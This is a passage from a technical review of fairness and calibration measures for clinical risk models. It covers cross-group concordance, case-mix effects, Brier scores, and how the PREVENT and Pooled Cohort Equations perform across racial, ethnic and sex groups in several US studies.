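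Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, dealt with this for yes-or-no outcomes. Their xAUC is the chance that a person with the outcome in one group ranks above a person without it in another. In the June 2026 paper that the previous section drew on for its censoring weights, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to event times. Their cross-group concordance is

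$$\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}=P(r_i>r_j\mid Y_i<Y_j,\;G_i=a,\;G_j=b)$$

where $G$ is a patient's group. The order of the subscripts matters: the patient from group $a$ has the earlier event. When $a=b$, the measure is the ordinary within-group concordance.

The 20 comparable pairs in the cohort divide into four sets:

| Earlier event in | Later patient in | Correctly ranked | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
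| A | A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| B | B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| A | B | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B | A | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

In pairs with one patient from A and one from B, the model always puts the patient with the earlier event ahead when that patient is from A, but does so only three times in five when that patient is from B.

Wang and colleagues prove that the overall C-index is the average of these values, weighted by the number of pairs. Here that is

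$$\tfrac{5}{20}(1.00)+\tfrac{4}{20}(0.75)+\tfrac{6}{20}(1.00)+\tfrac{5}{20}(0.60)=0.85$$

The theorem holds because every comparable pair belongs to exactly one of the four sets. It shows how little a minority can affect the published C-index. If a group makes up 5% of patients, with the same event rate and follow-up as everyone else, about 90% of comparable pairs include nobody from that group. A model that scores 0.80 on those pairs and 0.60 on the rest still has an overall C-index of 0.78. The weights also depend on risk. If one group tends to have events later, its member has the event first in few cross-group pairs, and the model can rank those pairs badly without lowering the overall C-index much.

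Wang and colleagues use a separate censoring curve for each group, which changes Uno's weight from $1/K^2$ to $1/(K_aK_b)$. At year six in the cohort, $K_A$ is 1 and $K_B$ is 2/3, so B3's event has a weight of 1.5 in each pair with a patient from A and 2.25 in the pair with B4. Concordance within B rises from 0.75 to 0.81, and concordance for B before A rises from 0.60 to 0.67. The other two values stay at 1.

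With $k$ groups there are $k^2$ values, which quickly become hard to read as $k$ grows. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, August 2026), from the same Duke University team, proposes one number per group, the group-level concordance (gCI). It uses every comparable pair with at least one member from the group. In the cohort, gCI is $14/16=0.875$ for A and $12/15=0.80$ for B.

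The single number is simpler because it ignores which patient came first, and this can hide a large change. Suppose a developer multiplies all of group B's predicted risks by 2.5, so that they become 0.50, 0.375, 0.875 and 0.125:

| Measure | Original risks | B's risks × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall C-index | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Within A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A before B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
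| B before A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| gCI for A | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| gCI for B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model now favours B instead of A in comparisons between groups, and only the two cross-group values show this. The other rows match exactly by coincidence. But with only two groups, both gCIs always contain the same cross-group pairs, so a difference between them cannot show which group the model favours.

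### A lower index without a worse model

Patients with similar risks are harder to rank, even for a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly. For example, two groups can both have a mean risk of 15%, but in the first, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 25%, while in the second, the risks are 10% and 20%. The model will rank patients less well in the second group because their risks are closer together.

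In the first group, patients at 25% account for $0.25/0.30=83.3\%$ of the events and $0.75/1.70=44.1\%$ of the patients without an event. If each patient with an event is paired with each patient without one, the patient with the event has the higher prediction in $0.833\times0.559=46.6\%$ of pairs, and the two predictions tie in 46.1%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.696. The same calculation for the second group gives 0.598. The ten-point gap comes entirely from case mix (how the patients are spread over low and high risk), and no model with the same information could do better in the second group.

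Simulations show the same effect in a more realistic setting. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, fitted a model in one population and tested it in another where the predictor had the same effect but varied 25% less between patients. The median C-index, which equals the AUC here because the outcome was yes-or-no, fell from 0.92 to 0.88. When they instead simulated a new population in which patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect than in the original population, the C-index stayed at 0.92 even though the predictions were wrong.

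An auditor can separate the two causes by computing the index that the model would achieve if its predictions were correct. For each patient, a computer draws an artificial outcome using the predicted risk as the probability. It repeats this at least 100 times and measures how well the model ranks the artificial outcomes. In simulations by Nieboer and colleagues, this benchmark was about 0.88 when only the case mix had changed, which matched the observed index. When the predictor effect had also weakened, the benchmark was 0.96 and the observed index was 0.92. They then tested a model of death after traumatic brain injury from one trial in 14 other studies, where the index ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In one study, the index was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so a narrower spread of risk explained most of the drop from the original 0.71. In another, the index was 0.69 and the benchmark was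 0.74, which suggested a fault in the model.

An auditor can compute the same benchmark for each demographic group, but an observed index that matches it doesn't rule out a problem with the model. The benchmark takes the spread of predicted risks as given, and those risks can be too similar if the model lacks the information to tell patients apart. If a model predicted 15% for everyone in the first group above, the benchmark and the observed index would both be 0.5, even though better data would raise the index to 0.696. When a low index matches its benchmark, the patients may have similar risks, or the hospital may have recorded too little about them.

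Case mix also affects comparisons between groups. In the same example, a patient with an event from the 5%-and-25% group ranks above a patient without one from the other group 83% of the time. In the reverse direction, the figure is 56%. The two figures differ by 27 points even though every prediction is correct and the groups have the same average risk. Kallus and Zhou derive a general version of this result for normally distributed scores, where unequal spreads alone can make the two figures differ.

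### Stroke, light chains and heart disease

Wang and colleagues computed xCI for models of stroke, death and cardiovascular disease. For stroke, they combined three long-running US studies (Framingham Offspring, MESA and ARIC) and predicted ten-year risk in Black and White participants. They used a Cox model, a survival forest and an accelerated failure time model, which predicts event times directly. For death, they used the light-chain dataset, which covers 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over and includes blood levels of two immunoglobulin fragments, kappa and lambda. For cardiovascular disease, they tested PREVENT, a set of American Heart Association equations with separate formulas for men and women and no race term, on about 20,000 patients in Truveta, a large collection of US health records.

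| Model | Groups (first, second) | Within first | Within second | First before second | Second before first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, Cox | Black, White | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Stroke, survival forest | Black, White | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Stroke, accelerated failure time | Black, White | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |
| Light chain, Cox with sex | men, women | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
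| Light chain, Cox without sex | men, women | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | men, women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

An audit that compared patients only within groups would find the Cox stroke model slightly worse for Black participants, by 3.6 points. Across groups, the difference is much larger and in the opposite direction. The model correctly ranked 83.5% of Black-White pairs in which the Black participant had the earlier stroke, compared with 62.2% of those in which the White participant did.

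In the light-chain data, the Cox model with sex as a predictor did worse than chance at ranking man-woman pairs in which the woman died first. Leaving sex out almost closed the gap between these pairs and those in which the man died first, and it barely changed how well the model ranked patients of the same sex. Which model ranks man-woman pairs better overall depends on how often the man died first, which the results don't include. Based on the four cross-group values, the model with sex does better only if the man died first in more than 55% of these pairs, after weighting.

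The researchers then altered the data to show that removing sex from the model does not always work. They added 1 to every woman's kappa level and subtracted 1 from every woman's lambda level, so that the blood tests partly revealed a patient's sex. The model without sex then scored 0.775 when the man died first and 0.465 when the woman did. The Cox model with sex gave the same results as before, because its sex coefficient can offset any constant added to all women's measurements.

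For PREVENT, Wang and colleagues conclude that men are more likely than women to be correctly ranked ahead of the other sex, but that the disparity is not substantial. The four values support a more favourable reading, since women with early events are ranked correctly about as often as men with early events when compared with the same later patients. If the later patient is a man, the model ranks the pair correctly 74.5% of the time when the earlier event was a man's and 75.5% when it was a woman's. If the later patient is a woman, the figures are 81.5% and 82.5%. The gap between ranking men ahead of women (81.5%) and women ahead of men (75.5%) arises because men who stay well longer are harder to rank below others, probably since many of them have fairly high predicted risks.

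The same comparison gives a different result for stroke. The Cox model correctly ranked Black participants with early strokes against White participants with later times 83.5% of the time, and White participants with early strokes 75.4% of the time. When the participants with later times were Black, the figures were 71.8% and 62.2%. The model was therefore eight to ten percentage points less accurate for White participants with early strokes, whichever group they were compared with.

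Kallus and Zhou make this kind of comparison by ranking each group's patients with the outcome against everyone without it. In their model of ten-year coronary heart disease, which used 4,658 people from the Framingham study, the AUC was 0.768 within each sex. But men with the disease ranked above women without it 79.5% of the time, while women with the disease ranked above men without it 73.7%. When men and women with the disease were each ranked against everyone without it, the gap between them shrank to 2.9 points.

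### PREVENT by race, ethnicity and insurance

In the August paper, Wang and colleagues tested PREVENT's equation for atherosclerotic disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes, on 166,088 patients from Truveta. Average follow-up was 7.1 years, and 1.8% of patients had an event. They report both gCI and gAUC. The gAUC treats the outcome as yes or no and pairs each patient who had an event with each patient who did not. Again, at least one patient in each pair must be from the group.

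| Group | Within-group C-index | gCI | Within-group AUC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

PREVENT ranks patients almost equally well within each of the three race groups, but its gCI is more than seven points higher for Asian patients than for Black or White patients. The researchers present this as a disparity that within-group measures miss. A small group's gCI depends mostly on comparisons with patients in other groups. If event rates and follow-up are equal across groups, only about 5% of the pairs used to calculate gCI for Asian patients consist of two Asian patients, while about 53% of the pairs used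 for White patients consist of two White patients.

The order reverses on gAUC, however. Asian patients have the highest gCI of the three race groups but the lowest gAUC. Hispanic patients also fare worse on gAUC than on gCI, while publicly insured patients fare better, with a gCI of 0.630 and a gAUC of 0.825. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and do not explain the reversal.

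Both measures use the same scores for the same patients, and mostly the same pairs. With so few events, nearly every comparable pair consists of one patient who had an event and one who did not. The main difference is that gCI omits a pair if the event-free patient left follow-up before the other's event. Even if the model ranked the omitted pairs no better than chance, they would have to make up 38% of the gAUC pairs to bring the result for Asian patients down from 0.840 to 0.710. Such a large share is hard to reconcile with an average follow-up of seven years.

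A more likely explanation, though only a conjecture, is that the two calculations weighted two kinds of cross-group comparison differently. If a group's predicted risks are low, its event-free members are easy to rank below patients from other groups who have events, but its members who have events are hard to rank above other groups' event-free patients. The Asian and Hispanic figures look as if gCI mostly reflected the easy comparisons and gAUC the hard ones. The public insurance figures fit the same pattern for a group with high predicted risks. By definition, though, both measures should include both kinds of comparison, in roughly equal numbers if event rates are similar. Someone could check this with the team's published code. Until then, these gCI values are weak evidence about which groups PREVENT ranks poorly.

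Neither paper gives confidence intervals for its results on real patients. In the August paper, Wang and colleagues warn that estimates for small groups are highly uncertain, and recommend calculating intervals with the bootstrap or a method by DeLong and colleagues. At the average event rate, the 9,175 Black patients would have about 165 events, and a standard formula for the AUC gives a margin of error of about four points either way. The race groups' within-group C-indexes differ by less than one point, which is therefore far too little to interpret. The difference between 0.840 and 0.710 is probably too large to be chance. Kallus and Zhou report standard errors, and their gap of 5.8 points between men and women in Framingham is about 2.4 times its standard error.

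### Does asymmetry show unfairness?

Wang and colleagues treat a large difference between the two cross-group directions as a sign of unfairness, because patients with similar needs then have different chances of being put first. But a correct model can produce the largest possible difference. For example, if a model's only input is group, and group A truly has a higher risk than group B, a correct model assigns everyone in A a higher risk than anyone in B. It then ranks every cross-group pair correctly when the patient from A has the earlier event (a value of 1) and none correctly when the patient from B does (a value of 0).

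The effect remains in real models, which have more information. Wang and colleagues analyse an artificial population in which event times depend on group, one measured characteristic and chance. They show that raising the predicted risk of everyone in group A improves the ranking of cross-group pairs in which the A patient has the event first, worsens it for pairs in which the B patient does, and changes nothing within either group. The next table uses the effect sizes from their simulation, and a higher score means an earlier expected event. Group A's true extra risk is 0.8 on the scale of the score, and the A patient has the earlier event in 79% of cross-group pairs.

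| Extra risk the model gives A | A before B | B before A | All cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group left out) | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 (the true difference) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Concordance is 0.75 within both groups in every row. The correct model ranks the most pairs correctly and has the largest asymmetry in absolute value. To make ranking equally accurate whichever group's member has the earlier event, a developer would have to give A only about a third of its true extra risk. In the stroke data, the model ranks pairs more accurately when the Black participant has the earlier event. Black Americans have higher stroke rates than White Americans, so this asymmetry may simply reflect a real difference in risk. If so, removing it could give high-risk Black patients lower priority.

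Kallus and Zhou acknowledge the problem in their measure. When event rates differ, calling the asymmetry unfair assumes that people with the outcome should face similar chances of misranking in each group, however common the outcome is there. Some people will reject this moral position. Its defenders can point to a woman in the light-chain data who died early. She needed attention as much as a man who died at the same time, but the model was less likely to rank her ahead of others because most women live longer. Opponents can reply that nobody knew at the time of prediction that she would die early, and that doctors can only act on the risk they can estimate.

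Wang and colleagues reply that asymmetry matters when patients compete for something scarce, such as a place on a waiting list or a specialist referral, because it shows who tends to lose out when the model makes a mistake. They accept that accurate risk estimates and error rates at the treatment threshold may matter more when a cheap preventive drug is available to everyone who qualifies.

Even in a queue, the harm depends on what patients gain from a correct ranking. The researchers point out that a correct ranking can help both patients: one gets a colonoscopy that is needed and the other avoids one that isn't. They define a group's benefit as

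$$U(a)=\alpha\,\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}+\beta\,\mathrm{xCI}_{b,a}$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of being correctly placed first and $\beta$ the value of being correctly placed second. Subtracting the same expression for group $b$ gives $(\alpha-\beta)(\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}-\mathrm{xCI}_{b,a})$. If the two benefits are equal, the asymmetry gives neither group an advantage. For a transplant or an urgent appointment, $\alpha$ is much larger and the asymmetry translates almost directly into unequal benefit.

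This argument shows when asymmetry has consequences, but it doesn't distinguish a faulty model from a correct one. The benchmark that Nieboer and colleagues use for case mix could help if an auditor extended it to pairs from different groups. The auditor would simulate event times from the model's own predictions, calculate xCI in both directions, and compare the results with the observed values. In the example with only group as a predictor, the simulation would also give 1 and 0, so the auditor would have no reason to conclude that the model is faulty. If the observed value for B before A were well below the simulated one, the model would probably be ranking B's high-risk patients too low. The simulation relies on accurate predicted risks, so the auditor also has to check those risks against observed outcomes in each group.

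## Whether predicted risks match observed risks in each group

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In a well-calibrated ten-year model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event within ten years. A clinic that offers a drug to everyone above a set ten-year risk needs accurate risk predictions, and a model can rank patients well but still predict the wrong risks. For example, halving every predicted risk would leave the C-index unchanged, but far fewer people would qualify for the drug.

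### The level of risk in a group

The simplest measure is the predicted-to-observed ratio, a group's mean predicted risk divided by its observed risk. A ratio above 1 means the model overestimates the group's risk. Some papers report the inverse, observed risk divided by predicted (or "expected") risk. The observed risk should be a Kaplan–Meier estimate for the same time horizon as the predictions, or an equivalent weighted estimate.

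In the eight-patient cohort, the model understates risk in both groups, and much more so in B:

| Group | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk (Kaplan–Meier) | Ratio | Ratio if leavers count as event-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.1875 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

Counting the people who left as event-free lowers B's observed risk to 0.50 and makes the model look better in that group than the Kaplan–Meier estimate does. Each group's true share with an event is either 50% or 75%, so A's ratio lies between 0.47 and 0.70 and B's between 0.25 and 0.375. Among these eight people, the model therefore understated B's risk more, whatever happened to A3 and B2.

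### Errors that cancel out

A ratio of 1 between predicted and observed risk can hide large errors if the model overstates risk for some patients in a group and understates it for others. To find such errors, analysts usually sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and draw a calibration curve, which plots each tenth's Kaplan–Meier risk against its mean predicted risk. Where the model overstates risk, points fall below the diagonal. In a small group, a tenth may contain only a few events, so its point can be far from the diagonal by chance.

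The calibration intercept and slope summarise the curve. With $p$ for predicted risk and $O$ for observed risk, the usual version fits a line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{O}{1-O}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope $\beta$ is 1 if risk rises as steeply as the model predicts. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high relative to the low ones. To measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, the analyst fixes $\beta$ at 1 and estimates $\alpha$ alone. A positive $\alpha$ means the model understates risk. Other analysts group patients into tenths by predicted risk and fit one straight line to the observed and predicted risks across the tenths. They also call the slope of this line the calibration slope, although it can differ from $\beta$.

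The integrated calibration index is the average distance between the predictions and a smooth calibration curve, ignoring direction. Take an invented group in which half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half 20%, and three models that each get those risks wrong:

| Predicted risks | Ratio | Slope, log-odds | Slope, straight line | Integrated calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
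| 15% and 30% | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.075 |
| 15% and 25% | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

The top-row model has a perfect ratio but a poor slope. The bottom-row model overstates average risk by a third, yet its straight-line slope is exactly 1. Readers who assume a slope of 1.00 means the model is accurate will miss that error unless they also see the intercept.

These measures all apply to one horizon, but D-calibration, from *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), tests the whole survival curve. For each patient who had an event, the analyst takes the survival probability the model predicted for the time of that event. If the model is right, a tenth of these probabilities should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A patient censored when predicted survival was 0.7 would have had the event at some value below 0.7, so the analyst counts one-seventh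 of that patient in each of the seven lowest tenths.

The test is weak when events are rare, because it assumes that patients without an event are spread across the scale. If 2% of patients have the event, this assumption places the other 98%, and the distribution looks almost even however poor the model is. The test also has to be run within each group, because overstated risk in one group can offset understated risk in another.

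### The Brier score and rare events

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower is better. Erika Graf and colleagues adapted it to censored data in 1999 by adding censoring weights:

$$\mathrm{BS}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\frac{\Delta_i\,\mathbf 1(T_i\le\tau)\,(1-p_i)^2}{\hat K(T_i)}+\frac{\mathbf 1(i\text{ event-free at }\tau)\;p_i^2}{\hat K(\tau)}\right]$$

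*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that, with correct weights, the expected Brier score is the same as if nobody had left the study. In the cohort, group-specific weights give a Brier score of 0.135 for group A and 0.319 for group B.

The score combines the model's error with uncertainty that no model can remove. For a patient with true risk $q$ and predicted risk $p$, the formula in Hoessly (2025), *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, rearranges to

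$$E[\mathrm{BS}]=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

For people with the same true risk, the expected Brier score is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between predicted and true risk. Only the second term depends on the prediction. The first is largest at a risk of 50% and shrinks as events become rarer. Suppose a model predicts 10% for everyone in a group whose true risk is 5%, and correctly predicts 20% for everyone in another. The expected score is $0.0475+0.0025=0.05$ in the first group and 0.16 in the second. Lower scores are better, so the model scores about three times better in the group whose risk it doubles. Hoessly therefore advises against comparing Brier scores between populations with different event rates, and event rates often differ between demographic groups.

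A scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the score from predicting the group's observed risk for everyone. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes it as useful for comparing settings with different event rates. The scaled score is 0.46 for group A and −0.36 for group B, so in group B the model does worse than predicting the group's observed risk for everyone.

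Scaling doesn't remove the effect of case mix, though. For the two groups in the previous section with a mean risk of 15%, a perfect model has a scaled score of 0.078 if the risks are 5% and 25%, and 0.020 if they are 10% and 20%. The ratio and the curve are more useful for checking whether a group's predicted risks are too high or too low.

### PREVENT in Asian, Pacific Islander and White adults

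Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, tested the American Heart Association's equations on 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which both insures and treats its members. The study included everyone aged 30 to 79 who was enrolled on 30 September 2009 and had reported being non-Hispanic and Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or White. It followed them for up to ten years, stopping earlier if they had a cardiovascular event, died or left the plan. In total, 31,556 people had a heart attack, stroke, fatal coronary disease or heart failure, which together made up total cardiovascular disease.

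The researchers excluded people with earlier disease and people without a recorded cholesterol, blood pressure or kidney measurement. Those excluded were younger and less often on treatment. Smoking status was missing for about 30% of members, and the researchers treated these members as non-smokers because most members reported during follow-up that they had never smoked. This makes predicted risks somewhat too low, but if a tenth of the members with missing status smoked and smoking doubled their risk, correcting for it would raise mean predicted risk by only about 3%.

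The base equation uses routine measurements. The full equation adds blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and neighbourhood deprivation when these are available. The observed risks are Kaplan–Meier estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Members | C-index, base | Ratio, base | Ratio, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.764 | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.757 | 0.86 (0.76–0.95) | 0.74 |
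| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.773 | 1.18 (1.14–1.21) | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.806 | 1.29 (1.19–1.40) | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.760 | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 0.91 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.757 | 1.23 (1.12–1.37) | 0.98 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.748 | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.07 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.761 | 1.08 (0.97–1.18) | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.738 | 1.23 (1.08–1.38) | 0.97 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 0.755 | 1.04 (0.91–1.19) | 0.83 |

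The C-indices of the three broad groups are within two points of each other, so an audit of ranking alone would find little difference between them. But the base equation understated risk by 16% for the White majority and overstated it by 18% for Asian members. A single ratio of predicted to observed risk for everyone in the study would be roughly 0.88, judging by the groups' event rates, and would suggest that the equation understated risk for every group.

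The 1.18 for Asian members averages very different results. The equation was nearly accurate for Filipino members and for those from Southeast Asian groups other than Vietnamese, but it overstated Korean members' risk by 39%. Filipino members make up almost a third of the Asian total and lower the overall ratio, so a health system with more Chinese and fewer Filipino patients would probably get a higher ratio from the same equation. Nearly a quarter of Asian members had not specified an ethnicity, so they count in the total but in none of the separate groups.

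Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander members had the opposite error, with predicted risks that were too low. US datasets have often merged them with Asian members. Doing so here would hide the error, because they would make up only 7% of the combined group and barely change the Asian ratio.

Au and colleagues suggest that the additional risk factors in the full equation may explain its better calibration among Asian members. But the full equation predicted lower risks in every group, which improved calibration where the base equation had overestimated risk and worsened it where the base equation had already underestimated risk. The White ratio fell to 0.63. The Asian ratio was 40% higher than the White ratio with the base equation and 52% higher with the full equation, so the relative gap grew even though the Asian ratio moved closer to 1.

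### A more favourable study from Northern California

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, were more positive, concluding that PREVENT accurately predicted events in diverse Asian and Hispanic populations. They studied 361,778 primary care patients at Sutter Health, a third of whom were Asian or Hispanic. For total cardiovascular disease, the calibration slope was 0.84 in Asian, 1.02 in Hispanic, 1.16 in Black and 1.18 in White patients.

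These results and Au and colleagues' results differ less than the two papers' conclusions do. Yan and colleagues fitted a straight line across tenths of predicted risk and interpreted a slope below 1 as overstated risk. On that reading, PREVENT overstated risk in Asian patients and understated it in White patients, as it did at Kaiser. Chinese patients had the lowest slope of any Asian group, 0.73.

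Part of the remaining difference is between the calibration slope and the average level of predicted risk. Asian Indian patients had a slope of 0.99, close to the ideal of 1, which the researchers call the best calibration among the Asian groups. But they also report predicted-to-observed ratios from 1.23 in Japanese patients to 1.54 in Chinese patients, with the other Asian groups in between, so the equation overstated Asian Indian patients' average risk by at least 23%.

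The two teams also seem to have calculated observed risk differently. Yan and colleagues give an observed ten-year risk of 5.5% for Hispanic patients. This is exactly the share with a recorded event, 2,249 of 40,897, although the average Hispanic patient was followed for only 7.7 years. It looks as if they counted patients with shorter follow-up as event-free, which raises the ratio. A rough correction assumes that events occurred at a steady rate:

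| Sutter patients | Published ratio | Corrected for follow-up | Ratio at Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Japanese | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Hispanic | 1.06 | 0.84 | not studied |

For Chinese patients, the correction removes almost all of the disagreement between the studies. For Hispanic patients, PREVENT slightly overestimates risk before the correction and substantially underestimates it afterward, so the finding that it predicts their risk well is less certain than it appears.

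The studies also differed in setting and in how they defined an event. Yan and colleagues required at least two primary care visits and counted any diagnosis code for cardiovascular disease, including those from outpatient appointments. Au and colleagues relied mainly on hospital discharge diagnoses. A looser definition finds more events, which lowers the ratio of predicted to observed risk. Each ratio may be accurate for the patients and event definition used in that study, but other hospitals can't assume that either one applies to their own patients.

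One comparison at Sutter suggests that recorded risk factors do not fully explain the differences between groups. Filipino and Mexican patients had similar average age, blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function, and similar rates of diabetes, but the slope was 0.77 for Filipino patients and 1.01 for Mexican patients.

### Black adults in their thirties

Au and colleagues did not include Black or Hispanic members. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) included both, in a study of 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 at the same health system. The equation predicted about half the total cardiovascular disease risk observed in Black adults, with a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.54 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65). The ratio was between 0.96 and 1.07 in the other groups. The equation still ranked Black adults by risk as well as it ranked any other group, with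 a C-index of 0.72, tied for the highest.

Relative to observed risk, the underprediction is larger for the young Black adults than for White adults aged 30 to 79, whose ratio is 0.84, but it is slightly smaller in percentage points. Event rates in the two studies imply an observed ten-year risk of about 2.0% for the young Black adults, compared with a predicted risk of about 1.1%. For the White adults, the observed risk is about 7.9% and the predicted risk about 6.6%. Auditors should report both the ratio and the difference in percentage points, because a treatment decision depends on whether the error moves a patient across the treatment threshold.

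Gauen and colleagues also found similar Brier scores in every group except Black adults, for whom they describe accuracy as "markedly lower". Hoessly warns about this kind of comparison. Black adults had about twice the event rate of the others, so even a model that assigned everyone their group's true average risk would score about 0.020 for them and 0.010 for everyone else. Understating the average risk by 0.9 percentage points adds less than 0.0001. The equation was wrong for Black adults, but the Brier gap comes almost entirely from their higher event rate.

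The study then used significance tests to classify the equation as fair or biased, starting with whether predictions matched outcomes within each group. Only Asian and Pacific Islander adults passed, and they had the fewest events (143). Hispanic adults failed with a ratio of 1.07 and a slope of 0.98. These tests detect smaller errors in larger groups, so a minority group can pass simply because it is small.

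### What counts as the observed risk

The observed risk, which is the denominator of the ratio, can also be wrong. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) points out that PREVENT's predictions allow for deaths from other causes, while the Kaplan–Meier estimates in many tests of it do not. PREVENT can therefore appear to understate risk in groups where such deaths are common. If the observed risk were inflated by 5%, as in the earlier stroke example with other deaths at 1% a year, a true ratio of 0.88 would become 0.84. This could not explain the ratio of 0.54 in people in their thirties, because few people that age die of any cause.

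*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.5 million US veterans, avoided the problem by using cumulative incidence, according to Harris and colleagues, and still found a slope of 1.29 in Black veterans against 1.09 overall. But the paper describes the slopes as similar across racial and ethnic groups.

Harris and colleagues propose a further cause. PREVENT treats all non-cardiovascular deaths as one category, but the mix of cancer, overdose, suicide and injury differs between populations. They predict that the equation will understate risk where overdose and injury deaths are unusually common. The error may go the other way, because extra deaths from other causes leave fewer people to have a heart attack, which should make the equation overstate risk. Harris and colleagues say their idea needs a direct test.

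Observed risk also varies by hospital, and so does the gap between groups. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a study of 270,320 patients in four US health systems. PREVENT understated the risk of atherosclerotic disease in three of them and came closer in the fourth. It understated women's risk more than men's at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, but men's more than women's at Mount Sinai. Results by race and ethnicity also varied between the systems.

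Calibration for the same ethnic group can also differ between countries. The American College of Cardiology's *New Research Adds to Growing Evidence on Use of PREVENT Equations* (2025) reports that PREVENT had good calibration among 7.7 million adults in Korea. Among Korean members of Kaiser in the United States, however, it overstated risk by 39%. A calibration ratio describes an equation in one group at one place and time, so using the Kaiser figure to correct for Korean ancestry in Seoul would be a mistake.

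Even within one hospital, the result depends on whether patients with incomplete records are included. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared 127,151 Duke patients with complete data to a larger set of 406,230, with missing values replaced by the median for the patient's race and sex. PREVENT understated risk more in the larger set. Both California studies used only patients with complete measurements. Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 people for this reason, almost as many as they kept, so their results may not hold for patients who rarely have blood tests.

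### The Pooled Cohort Equations

Before PREVENT, US doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) notes that these equations are based on older studies of mostly Black and White participants. They overestimate risk by a wide margin in more recent patients.

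*Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both sets of equations on 559,241 Kaiser members aged 40 to 75 who had no diabetes and took no statins at the start. The older Pooled Cohort Equations predicted 1.80 to 2.18 times the observed risk, with calibration slopes of 0.32 to 0.45, while PREVENT predicted 0.85 to 1.36 times the observed risk. The overall C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.741 for both the older equations and PREVENT's base version, so ranking alone would have given no reason to switch.

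Other populations show the same pattern. Among veterans, Mathew and colleagues found a slope of 0.51 for the older equations and 1.15 for the version of PREVENT that predicts the same outcome. At Sutter, Yan and colleagues found slopes significantly below 1 for the older equations in every racial and ethnic group.

Replacing the older equations corrected an error that affected everyone, but that does not by itself close the gap between groups. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the highest ratio was 1.2 times the lowest for the older equations and 1.6 times for PREVENT, although the PREVENT range combines the base and full versions, which overstates the spread for either one. A 2026 US cholesterol guideline has replaced the older equations with PREVENT, according to a review, *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

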